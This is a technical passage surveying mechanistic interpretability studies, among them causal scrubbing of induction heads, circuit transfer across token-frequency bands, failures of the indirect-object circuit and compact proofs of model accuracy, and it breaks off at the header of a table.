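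The data were passages of web text, cut off at various points, and the network had to predict the next token. Redwood kept only passages whose last token was on a whitelist. To build the list, the researchers compared two simple predictors. One used only how often each token follows the current one in general, and the other also raised the odds of tokens that had followed the current token earlier in the same text. A token went on the list if this adjustment clearly lowered the average loss after it. Redwood didn't check whether repetition helped in each passage, so the data include passages where copying gives the wrong answer. The last token is known before the network runs, so this condition can be checked on untested inputs, as extrapolation requires.

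On these passages the network's loss was 0.160. When Redwood replaced the two induction heads' output with their output on unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The heads therefore account for a gap of 0.053, and each description gets a score for how much of that gap it closes:

loss recovered = (0.213 − L) / 0.053

L is the loss after making every swap the description permits. A score of 0% means the description does no better than scrambling the heads, and 100% means the swaps leave the loss unchanged.

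The standard picture is the two-head mechanism from the "cat" example. Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", and the tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". The current token is then "urs", and the heads should promote "ley". The mechanism amounts to one claim about each of the three things an attention head computes:

- The query, which the head computes at the current position, depends only on the current token.
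- The key, which it computes at each earlier position and compares with the query, depends only on what the previous-token head copied there.
- The value, which the head passes on from wherever it attends, depends only on the token at that position.

Tested separately, the query claim recovered 51% of the loss, the key claim 79% and the value claim 90%. Together they recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Redwood had described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads and asked them to guess the result. Their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently didn't regard the standard picture as complete.

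Redwood then tried five more descriptions. The names in the table are informal labels, and the rows follow the order of the original study.

| Description | What it adds or changes | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard picture | The three claims above | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Average attention | The induction heads also use the other first-layer heads, but only through their typical attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
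| Three tokens | Queries and keys can depend on the last three tokens at their position | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Unrestricted heads | Four first-layer heads can respond to anything in the text | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplified heads | For queries, three of those four act as if they attended only to the current token; keys go back to the three-token rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Simplified heads with exceptions | As above, plus a rule for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

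Redwood tried the three-token description because it suspected that induction heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" both do in the example. It also tried other ranges, and three tokens was the shortest that captured nearly all of the effect.

Redwood developed the unrestricted version after examining the first-layer heads. Some attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, wherever they appear. In one passage, such a head attended to every "Democratic". The copies are in different places in each text, so the head's attention looks diffuse when averaged over many texts, and replacing its attention pattern with one from another text stops it from attending to the copies. Redwood therefore let the previous-token head and three heads of this kind run on the real text without any swaps.

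The simplified version uses the fact that a first-layer head receives only the tokens, so attending to an earlier "Democratic" gives the same output as attending to the current one. Redwood split each of the three heads' outputs into the output the head would give if it attended only to the current token, plus a remainder. It then replaced the remainder with one from unrelated text. The query score stayed at 97%, so the remainder had little effect on it.

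The exceptions concern the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. When an apostrophe takes up two tokens, as in one passage's "I've", the head skips from "ve" back to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" or "an" and at a period or the word "to". The final description uses a short list of such cases to sort positions into typical and atypical, and permits swaps within each group. The researchers call this description "clearly somewhat wrong" because the atypical cases differ from one another, but it raised the key score from 91% to 94%.

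In every row, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard picture, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the measured joint score is 0.35. This pattern may be specific to this network. If it held more widely, a description made up of ten claims that each recover 97% would recover only about 74%. Researchers who check claims one at a time would then overestimate how much the full description recovers.

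### Why the 91% description claims less than the 86% one

From the standard picture up to the unrestricted heads, each of Redwood's hypotheses is looser than the one before, although Redwood called the later ones "refined". Each lets the induction heads depend on more of the text, so it permits fewer swaps and its test is easier to pass. At the limit, the hypothesis that everything matters permits no swaps and recovers 100% by construction, but it implies nothing about how the network works.

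The description with unrestricted heads is partway to that limit. It implies that values depend on little besides the token at their position and that most of the first layer contributes in a simple way, but it doesn't restrict what the four heads respond to. The version with simplified heads adds that restriction and scores five points lower, a difference of about 0.003 in loss. Redwood was satisfied with the unrestricted version's 91% score but thought it ruled out too little, so it looked for a more specific description that was nearly as accurate.

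Under the simplified version, the query depends only on the last three tokens. Two texts that end in the same three tokens should therefore give nearly the same query, so a test on one is evidence about the other. Under the unrestricted version, any earlier token might change the query through one of the four heads, so a researcher would have to run those heads on a new text before predicting its attention.

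Accuracy sometimes improved without a loss of detail. The query score rose from 87% to 97% between the three-token version and the one with simplified heads, apparently without letting the query depend on any more of the text. The researchers had found a better way to divide up what the first-layer heads do.

### What "loss recovered" can hide

The percentage doesn't measure how much of the mechanism the researcher has explained. *Causal scrubbing* points out that it can exceed 100% or fall below zero and that it isn't very meaningful as a fraction. It also doesn't measure coverage, the share of inputs on which the description is true, because it averages over inputs.

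The score also depends on the baseline. In the induction study, 0% was the loss with the induction heads scrambled. In its general account of the method, Redwood instead sets 0% at the loss after shuffling the correct answers, which is worse than an uninformed guess. Redwood used this second baseline for another small transformer, which judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Shuffling gave a loss of 4.30, and the most detailed description had a loss of 1.22, so it recovered 72%. But about 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always predicted that probability would have had a loss of about 0.57, lower than the description's. Redwood still considered the description informative, because the scrubbed network remained very confident and so each mistake added a lot to its loss.

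Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Researchers who later tried causal scrubbing on small artificial programs with known workings found false descriptions that made the program do better on some inputs and worse on others, and so recovered the full loss. One reason to use the average anyway is that a stricter comparison would penalize a description for failing to reproduce random noise in the network's behavior, which may not affect how well the network handles new inputs. But a mechanism that helps on one class of inputs and hurts on another isn't noise, and its average effect will change if the mix of inputs does.

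The same researchers gave an example of a description that passes every test but fails to extrapolate. Their program took two numbers between 1 and 9 and checked whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. The description "it checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁" got a perfect score because the two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers. But if x₀ is −1 and x₁ is 2, the program outputs "true" and the description predicts "false". Swapping the test numbers could not have revealed this difference because they were all positive.

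The score also depends on which inputs the researchers include. Redwood's percentages apply to the passages that ended in whitelisted tokens, and the researchers report lower percentages when the same experiments cover all tokens.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models copy rare tokens through a different mechanism, a question Niu and colleagues had left open. It used the same copying task on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers divided words by their frequency in Pythia's training text into four bands of 703 lowercase words each, matched for word length. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Each 21-token prompt consisted of a five-word pattern, a target, ten distractors and the pattern again.

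An algorithm called ACDC finds circuits by trying to remove each of a network's connections in turn. It replaces the value that normally flows along the connection with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated pattern. If the network's output barely changes, ACDC leaves the connection out. Running ACDC three times in each of five conditions on five models gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, the circuits kept between about 3% and 12% of the connections on average, and each recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

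The circuits looked different across bands. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared 37% of their combined connections. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in that model, with 3.2% of all connections in the lowest band and 2.5% in the highest. From these results, a researcher could easily have written a detailed description with one circuit for common words and another for rare ones.

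Several tests counted against the idea that each band has its own mechanism. If connections found in only one band's circuits did something special for that band, they should mainly help there. But adding them to the connections shared by all conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four models above 70 million parameters, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The team also ran interchange interventions, transplanting activity between pairs of prompts. In those four models, the output followed the transplanted activity at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

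The shared connections contain most of the familiar mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads. The rest of any single circuit seems to depend a lot on the order in which the algorithm pruned connections. A network often has several routes that can do the same job, and small differences in the inputs determine which one survives. Two runs on the same band also differed. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs, yet a circuit from one run worked about as well on another run's prompts as on its own. A list of one circuit's connections is very specific, but much of it would not apply to the next run's circuit.

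Keeping only the connections shared by all five conditions also fails. Those connections recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The "three of five" rule works because it allows the circuits to use different but equivalent routes.

The circuits generally transferred, but not always equally well in both directions. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92% on higher-frequency words, but circuits from the two higher-frequency bands scored only 72% on lower-frequency ones. The full model scored at least 92.9% on every band. Someone using a circuit derived from common words to predict how the model copies rarer ones would therefore have expected many failures that don't occur. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits, which contain most of the connections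 that the high-frequency ones use. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, circuits again transferred broadly, but the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

Token frequency is still relevant. In the smallest model, accuracy rose from 30% on the lowest frequency band to 67% on the highest, while in the other four models the differences between bands weren't statistically significant. All five models reached their final prediction in later layers for rare words than for common ones, for unknown reasons. The main analysis leaves out the rarest words, which Niu and colleagues' findings suggest would be copied worst, because there were too few to match for length.

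### Crediting a circuit with connections it doesn't contain

A researcher can test a circuit at the edge level or the source level. In edge-level evaluation, only the connections that the circuit lists carry their normal activity, and all others carry activity from the corrupted prompt. In source-level evaluation, if the circuit lists any connection out of a head, all of that head's outgoing connections carry their normal activity. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level evaluation or something close to it.

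Depending on the model, the core shared by all five conditions was 12% to 62% accurate when tested at edge level and 51% to 99% accurate when tested at source level. The gap between the two grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest.

The source-level score applies to the claim that these heads are enough. The edge-level score applies to the more detailed claim that these heads are enough and work through these connections. Someone who reports the source-level score and then reasons from the listed connections is using evidence for the first claim to support the second.

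### How much the negative result can bear

A finding of no difference is informative only if the method could have detected one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two real mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the network should copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorized in training. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorized table on MLP layers. The same procedure separated the two rules in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, against 21% for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

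This is good evidence that the method can detect two mechanisms when they use separate parts of the network, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtler differences in a pretrained model, where two mechanisms might share most of their heads.

The transfer test could also miss small effects. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. With resampling ablation, the team found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. It attributes this to the ablation method, since the advantage nearly vanished when the team replaced activity with zeros and wasn't statistically significant when it used averages. That explanation is plausible but uncertain. Zeros reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for an advantage to appear. Also, as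 Redwood argues in favor of resampling, zeros and averages can put a network into states that no real input produces. Token frequency could therefore still have a small effect on the mechanism.

The study also examined only connections between components, not features inside them. ACDC keeps or removes each connection for all token positions at once, so two bands that used the same connection at different positions would look identical. The claim that the same circuit copies common and rare words is therefore about which heads and MLP layers pass information to which, and the bands could still differ at a finer level. The tested prompts contained no worked examples of the task.

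### What each description predicts for a new text

The example text in this section contains "the old harbor master", later contains "the new harbor wall", and ends with "the new harbor". Each word is one token. Before the final "harbor", the word has occurred twice, followed once by "master" and once by "wall". The descriptions in this section are based on different networks, but suppose that they all apply to the one reading this text.

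| Description | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Some heads copy earlier tokens | Words already in the text become somewhat more likely |
| Behavioral definition of an induction head | "Master" and "wall" both become more likely, by an unknown amount |
| Redwood's standard picture | The heads attend equally to "master" and "wall", apart from any effect of position |
| Redwood's simplified heads | "Wall" can get more attention, because "new" matches as well |
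| Redwood's unrestricted heads | Nothing definite until someone runs four first-layer heads on the text |
| Shared core of the 75 circuits | Nothing about the choice between the two words |

The standard picture makes the most definite prediction about attention, but its 35% score gives little reason to trust that prediction. The simplified heads don't determine whether "master" or "wall" gets more attention, but they do imply that the ratio between the two shouldn't depend on the rest of the text. A researcher could measure that ratio on a few short texts and apply it to longer ones, with some allowance for the 14% of the loss that the description doesn't recover. The shared core doesn't predict which word gets more attention, because Bayat Makou and colleagues used 16 different words in each prompt, so every repeated word had only one earlier match.

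The shared core supports a fairly confident prediction that the larger models will copy the target in a new prompt of the tested format, with a single match and unfamiliar but not very rare words. Circuits also transferred almost fully between prompts with and without the ten distractors. A loose description such as "it copies a token next to the match" would also cover prompts with the target before the pattern instead of after it, but the model's accuracy was 0% when the team tested these. The experiments on distance and frequency suggest that copying will be less reliable if the match is thousands of tokens back or consists of very rare words, but none of the six descriptions indicates by how much.

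## The indirect object circuit on prompts it was not derived from

Induction heads usually help a language model continue a repeated phrase, but in one of the most studied circuits they help it avoid predicting a repeated word. The model reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

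Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as likely as the other. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it also counts the model as wrong when a third word gets the highest logit.

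Wang and colleagues claim that the model runs this algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which perform the main steps. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has repeated. Inhibition heads act at the last word of the prompt, where they use that signal, mostly in the form of the first "John"'s position, to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name-mover heads then copy whichever name they attend to, which is now usually "Mary". Induction heads and previous-token heads give the model another way to detect the repeat. When the team disabled all the main name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

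To test the circuit, the team replaced all activity outside it with the average activity on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes information about which name repeats. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The team also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set they found left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model 3.09 apart, so the circuit was missing something.

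The circuit can be described by the three-step algorithm or by the list of heads and the connections between them. Neither description implies the other, because the same heads could run a different algorithm on another prompt, and other heads could run the same algorithm.

### Prompts that repeat both names

A prompt might say that John and Mary went to the store, add a sentence saying that Mary was happy, and end with "John gave a drink to". "Mary" is still the sensible answer, but both names now appear twice. Step 2 removes both, leaving step 3 with nothing to output. If the model followed the algorithm literally, it would favor neither name, so "Mary" should beat "John" about half the time.

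When Wang and colleagues tested such prompts, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was 0.4%, so the longer text wasn't the problem. They had correctly predicted from the mechanism that this new kind of prompt would cause errors. But the model was still right about three times in four, which the algorithm doesn't explain. They noticed that the inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" and acknowledged that this was beyond their analysis.

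Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They generated 200 prompts of each kind and added a variant that mentions Mary three times and John twice. An algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John" on this variant. The table gives average logit differences, where a positive number means the correct name is ahead.

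| Mentions of the correct name | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original format) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Nainani and colleagues report that the model prefers the correct name about 89% of the time with two mentions. That figure matches the odds of about 8.3 to 1 implied by the average logit difference of 2.12, and is not a count of correct answers. The same conversion gives 77% for three mentions. The conversion is only approximate, since it gives 97% for the original format, where Wang and colleagues counted 99.3%. Wording also seems to matter a good deal, because Wang and colleagues' own prompts with two mentions had an average logit difference of only 1.23.

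The circuit was a bad predictor of the model's behavior because it did better than the model, with nearly perfect accuracy on both new formats. Someone who ran the circuit on the three-mention prompts would expect the model's performance to hold up, but the model loses nearly two-thirds of its margin on them.

The circuit succeeds because of how researchers test it. In the original prompts, only John repeats, so the circuit's connections into the duplicate-token heads start only at the second "John". When researchers run the circuit alone, they replace the activity on every other path with an average, including the paths from the second "Mary". The duplicate-token heads then receive information about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer. The inhibition heads suppress that name, and the name movers copy Mary. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label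 for the second mention of the subject, and stress that it is a by-product of this ablation, not how the full model solves the task.

The effect is clearest in head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), an inhibition head. In the full model, it attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to John. Two other inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend much more to John even in the full model. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this is how the model still gets most of these prompts right, but it is unclear why those two heads attend more to John.

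### The same heads without the same algorithm

Nainani and colleagues then derived a new circuit for each new format using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes the signal along one route at a time. Both new circuits contained the same 26 heads as the original and added only ten connections for each extra mention of Mary, which raised the total from 110 to 120 and 130. The original connections therefore make up 92% and 85% of the new circuits. The extra connections cause the inhibition heads to suppress Mary as well, which made the circuits worse at the task but closer to the model. The new circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference.

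The evidence is fairly good that the same components handle the new prompts, although they leave about 23% of the margin unexplained, compared with 10% in the original format. This doesn't show that the model runs the same algorithm, and the rule "remove every name that appears more than once" is false for these prompts. The model appears to suppress both names, but not equally. The original list of connections failed because it was too detailed. It specified a source for the duplicate signal that was right only for prompts with one repeated name. The list of heads still holds, but it isn't detailed enough to predict that a second "Mary" would shrink the margin, or by how much.

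A looser algorithm might cover all three formats, such as "reduce attention to each repeated name by some amount, then copy the name with the most attention left". To predict anything from it, a researcher would have to know what determines those amounts. One clue is that both the model and the two-mention circuit do better when the correct name comes first. To explain this, Nainani and colleagues point to head 2.2, a previous-token head that mostly attends to whichever name came first. Their explanation seems incomplete, because if later heads suppress the name that head 2.2 picks out, one would expect the model to do worse when the correct name comes first. They leave a fuller study of this step to future work.

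### Failures on ordinary prompts

Nainani and colleagues changed the format of the prompts, but the circuit can also fail on prompts from the original templates. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for these failures by measuring the KL divergence between circuit and model, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. They examined the worst cases among a million pairs of inputs as well as the average. The second input in each pair supplies the replacement activity for everything outside the circuit.

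They did this for three published circuits: the indirect object circuit, one that completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and one in a small transformer that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Replacement input | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Same place and object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
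| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | Same except for parameter names | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Python parameters | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | Same event and century | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Later year | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

With matched replacement inputs, the indirect object circuit is close to the model on average. If the divergence of 0.59 was computed with natural logarithms, it means roughly that the circuit gives the words the model favors a little over half the probability the model does. But on a prompt that describes Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to", the model's top prediction was "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicted "Jacob".

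This prompt looks ordinary. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But basketballs also appear several times among the ten worst cases, so romance is at most part of the explanation. The dataset contained only eight objects, and the circuit could do just as badly on other objects.

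The results also depend heavily on how researchers choose the replacement inputs. The average divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15 when a prompt about a house could receive activity from a prompt about a garden. In defense of this harsher test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that nothing in the proposed mechanism depends on the place or the object, so swapping them should not affect the result. This is a good argument against the claim that the rest of the network doesn't matter, but it is less damaging to the claim that these heads choose between the two names. In several of the worst cases, the circuit's top prediction was "them", which is a natural ending for the replacement sentences because they contain three different people, as in "Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". Components outside the circuit had apparently carried over information from those sentences.

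On these prompts the algorithm gives the right answer, since "Stephen" is the name that doesn't repeat, and the model gives the same answer. But the more detailed claim, that the listed connections are enough to produce the answer, is false. On the prompts with two repeated names the algorithm was wrong too, so a researcher can't assume that the algorithm and the more detailed description will fail on the same inputs.

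The later-year circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases with unrestricted replacement inputs, its top prediction matched the model's. Most of those cases involved years such as 1694, which leave few possible endings, and one could have predicted from the task that the divergence would be largest there.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many samples such a check needs. About 1,300 independent pairs are enough to say with 95% confidence that the true 95th percentile lies below the sample's 96th. For the 99.9th percentile, at 99.9% confidence and with a smaller margin, it takes about 31,000. No sample size gives a bound on the worst case by this method.

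### Simplified networks that match only on familiar data

A description that closely matches a network on nearly all familiar inputs may stop matching it when the inputs change systematically. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on small transformers, where they could control exactly how the new data differed from the training data.

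Two-layer networks were trained on strings of balanced brackets such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket still open. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and the attention head in the second layer uses the depth to find the matching bracket. The networks were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

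The researchers then simplified the second-layer head with methods that interpretability researchers often use. In one version, they kept only the four directions, out of 32, along which the head's query and key vectors varied most on 1,000 training strings. The simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements but deviated considerably on unfamiliar ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. The remaining directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but not the finer distinctions that the network needs for new strings.

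Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The team replaced the head's attention with a rule that puts all of it on the highest-scoring token. The simplified network matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so a researcher using it to predict the original's behavior would have somewhat overestimated how well the original handled those inputs.

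Both simplified networks are precise enough to give a definite output for every string, but they were wrong on some of the new data because each ignored a detail that was irrelevant only on familiar strings. Friedman and colleagues note that fitting the simplification to a wider range of strings might help, but a researcher would have to know in advance which kinds of string to include.

The team found a similar pattern in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large for a head that behaves like an induction head. With that head simplified, the network made the same prediction as the original for repeated words 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because human-written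 code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. All these networks were small, and the team simplified one head at a time.

### One head that responds to different signals

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found more variation within the original format of the indirect object task than the three-step algorithm implies. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, they traced a separate circuit for each prompt. When a head attends to a token, their method identifies which earlier components caused this and the direction in the residual stream along which each one acted. They call each combination of a component and a direction a signal. Two circuits can therefore contain the same heads but differ in the signals that pass between those heads.

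Some prompts list the correct name first ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to"), and others list it second ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups based on name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed a larger number of small groups based on wording.

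Name-mover head 9.9 does the same job in both of GPT-2's groups, but the signals that direct its attention are very different. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues' automated labeling describes as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the name with that signal. When the correct name comes first, that signal doesn't help, and the head relies on more generic signals about repeated and parallel structure.

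"Head 9.9 copies the indirect object" is true of both groups, but it omits how the head finds the right name, which is needed to predict which rewordings will confuse the model. That detail suggests, for example, that longer lists of names might interfere with the pair signal.

There are several reasons for caution. A language model both wrote and judged the labels, and in a statistical test, the labels fit better than chance for only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model. The researchers also traced only prompts that the model got right, so their circuits don't show what happens when a cue misleads the model. Finally, they grouped the circuits by how much they overlap, but in their copying experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with little overlap can do the same computation, so some of the differences between groups may not matter.

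The team also traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with a multilingual model, mGPT. The model used the same components across languages, as earlier work had found, but many signals were specific to one language. Circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with correlations above 0.8, but these come from only six language pairs.

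### How often one circuit covers a whole task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how well circuits transfer between versions of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for instance by changing the number of people in the sentence or replacing names with single letters. For each variant, they derived a circuit made up of the top 5% of the model's connections and ran it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit matched the model less well than the variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain.

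Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. The indirect object task was among the worst, with 3 of its 21 pairs transferring in both directions, 14 in one and 4 in neither. In GPT-2 small, none of the task's seven pairs transferred in both directions. All the pairs for plain sequence copying transferred in both directions in all three models.

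This seems to conflict with Nainani and colleagues, who found that the model used the same 26 heads on every format, but the two studies describe the model at different levels of detail. Nainani and colleagues' list of heads also worked on new formats, but their original list of connections did not. The connection-level circuits of Rai and colleagues were too detailed to extend to other variants. Their failures don't always mean that the model uses a different mechanism. A circuit from an easy variant may leave out connections that the same mechanism needs for a harder one, in which case the harder variant's circuit would work on the easy variant but not the reverse. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

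Deriving one circuit from a wider mix of prompts doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues derived a single circuit for Llama-3.1-8B from a mix of two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. It scored 0.92 on addition, where 1 is a perfect match with the model, and 0.70 on the boxes. It did as well as or better than the circuits derived from each task separately. Each separate circuit scored poorly on the other task, at −0.17 and 0.12. Nearly all the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. The mixed circuit is too loose a description of a mechanism because it doesn't specify which connections handle which prompts, and its high score doesn't show that it contains two mechanisms.

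Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by the connections that matter for each one and deriving a circuit for each group. For all seven pairs of variants that did not transfer in either direction, their clustering put the two variants mostly in different groups. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialized in different variants. Random grouping produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses.

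Extrapolating to a new prompt requires assigning it to a group before running the model, and how to do so is still an open problem. GPT-2 small's two families of indirect object circuits avoid this problem because they differ in the order of the names, which is visible in the prompt. Pythia's families follow the wording of particular templates, so a sentence with new wording may not clearly belong to any of them.

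## Proofs that cover every input, and what detail costs them

Circuit studies check a description on sampled prompts, which leaves some doubt about all the others. If the network is small enough, researchers can remove that doubt by calculating from the weights what the description implies for every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned descriptions at several levels of detail into proofs that a network is right on at least X% of inputs. A higher X means the description guarantees more about untested inputs, and a shorter proof means it saves more checking.

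### Finding the largest of four numbers

The task is to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers on this task from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random examples, about 2.3% of the possible inputs. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

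Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and they all work similarly. The head gives each number an attention score that rises almost linearly with the number's size, by about 1.24 per unit. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The head then raises the logit of each number in proportion to the attention it gets. The order of the numbers barely matters, and neither does the direct path, which lets the last number affect the output without going through the head.

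In the input 10, 38, 40, 12, the number 38 is two below 40, so it gets 1/3.44², or about 0.084, times as much attention as 40. The other two numbers get practically none. So 40's share of the attention is 1/(1 + 0.084), or about 92%. When the head copies a number, it raises that number's logit above another's by about 22 on average. The lead of 40 over 38 is therefore roughly 0.92 × 22 − 0.08 × 22, or about 18, and the network correctly answers 40.

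This description is false for a few inputs. The head doesn't reliably copy the smallest numbers, up to about 6. This should matter only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

### From a description to a proof

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. This brute-force method gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

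A shorter proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is the result of running that calculation on a particular network. Wherever the description leaves something open, the calculation uses the value that would hurt accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal (worst-case) ablation. Errors in opposite directions on different inputs can't cancel out, as they can in the averaged scores of causal scrubbing.

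The cubic proof is named for how the amount of computation it needs grows with the size of the vocabulary. The network's output is the sum of what the head copies and what the direct path adds, and the order of the input numbers matters little. The head's contribution is a weighted average, so it can't be worse than the worst of the things it averages. Gross and colleagues use these facts to show that the network must be right on an input if it is right on a set of simpler ones with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number. Each simpler input helps to cover many complicated ones. For example, to show that the network is right on 10, 38, 40, 12, it is enough to check inputs such as 10, 10, 40, 12 and 38, 38, 40, 12, in whatever order is worst for the network.

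The sub-cubic proof also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of the numbers. It requires only that the smaller numbers all lie at least a certain distance below the largest, rather than checking them one at a time, and it assumes the worst case for which numbers they are and what the head copies from them. If any smaller number is closer than that, the proof counts the input as a failure.

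A rough calculation with typical values shows how this loses inputs. Full attention to the largest number puts its logit at least 7 above any other. Full attention to a smaller number could favor some wrong answer by as much as 43. If the runner-up is two below the largest, it gets about a twelfth as much attention, and 43/12 is less than 7, so the network is correct even in the worst case. If the runner-up is only one below, the ratio is about 3.4 instead of 12, and 43/3.4 is about 12.5, so the proof has to count a failure. The actual network would answer correctly on 39 and 40, because the head copies 39 instead of promoting the most harmful wrong answer. About 6% of all inputs have a runner-up exactly one below a single largest number, so leaving out what the head copies from the runner-up could lower the guarantee by about that much.

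### What each proof guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 networks. The table shows the main ones, with the average guarantee.

| Proof | What it takes from the description | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
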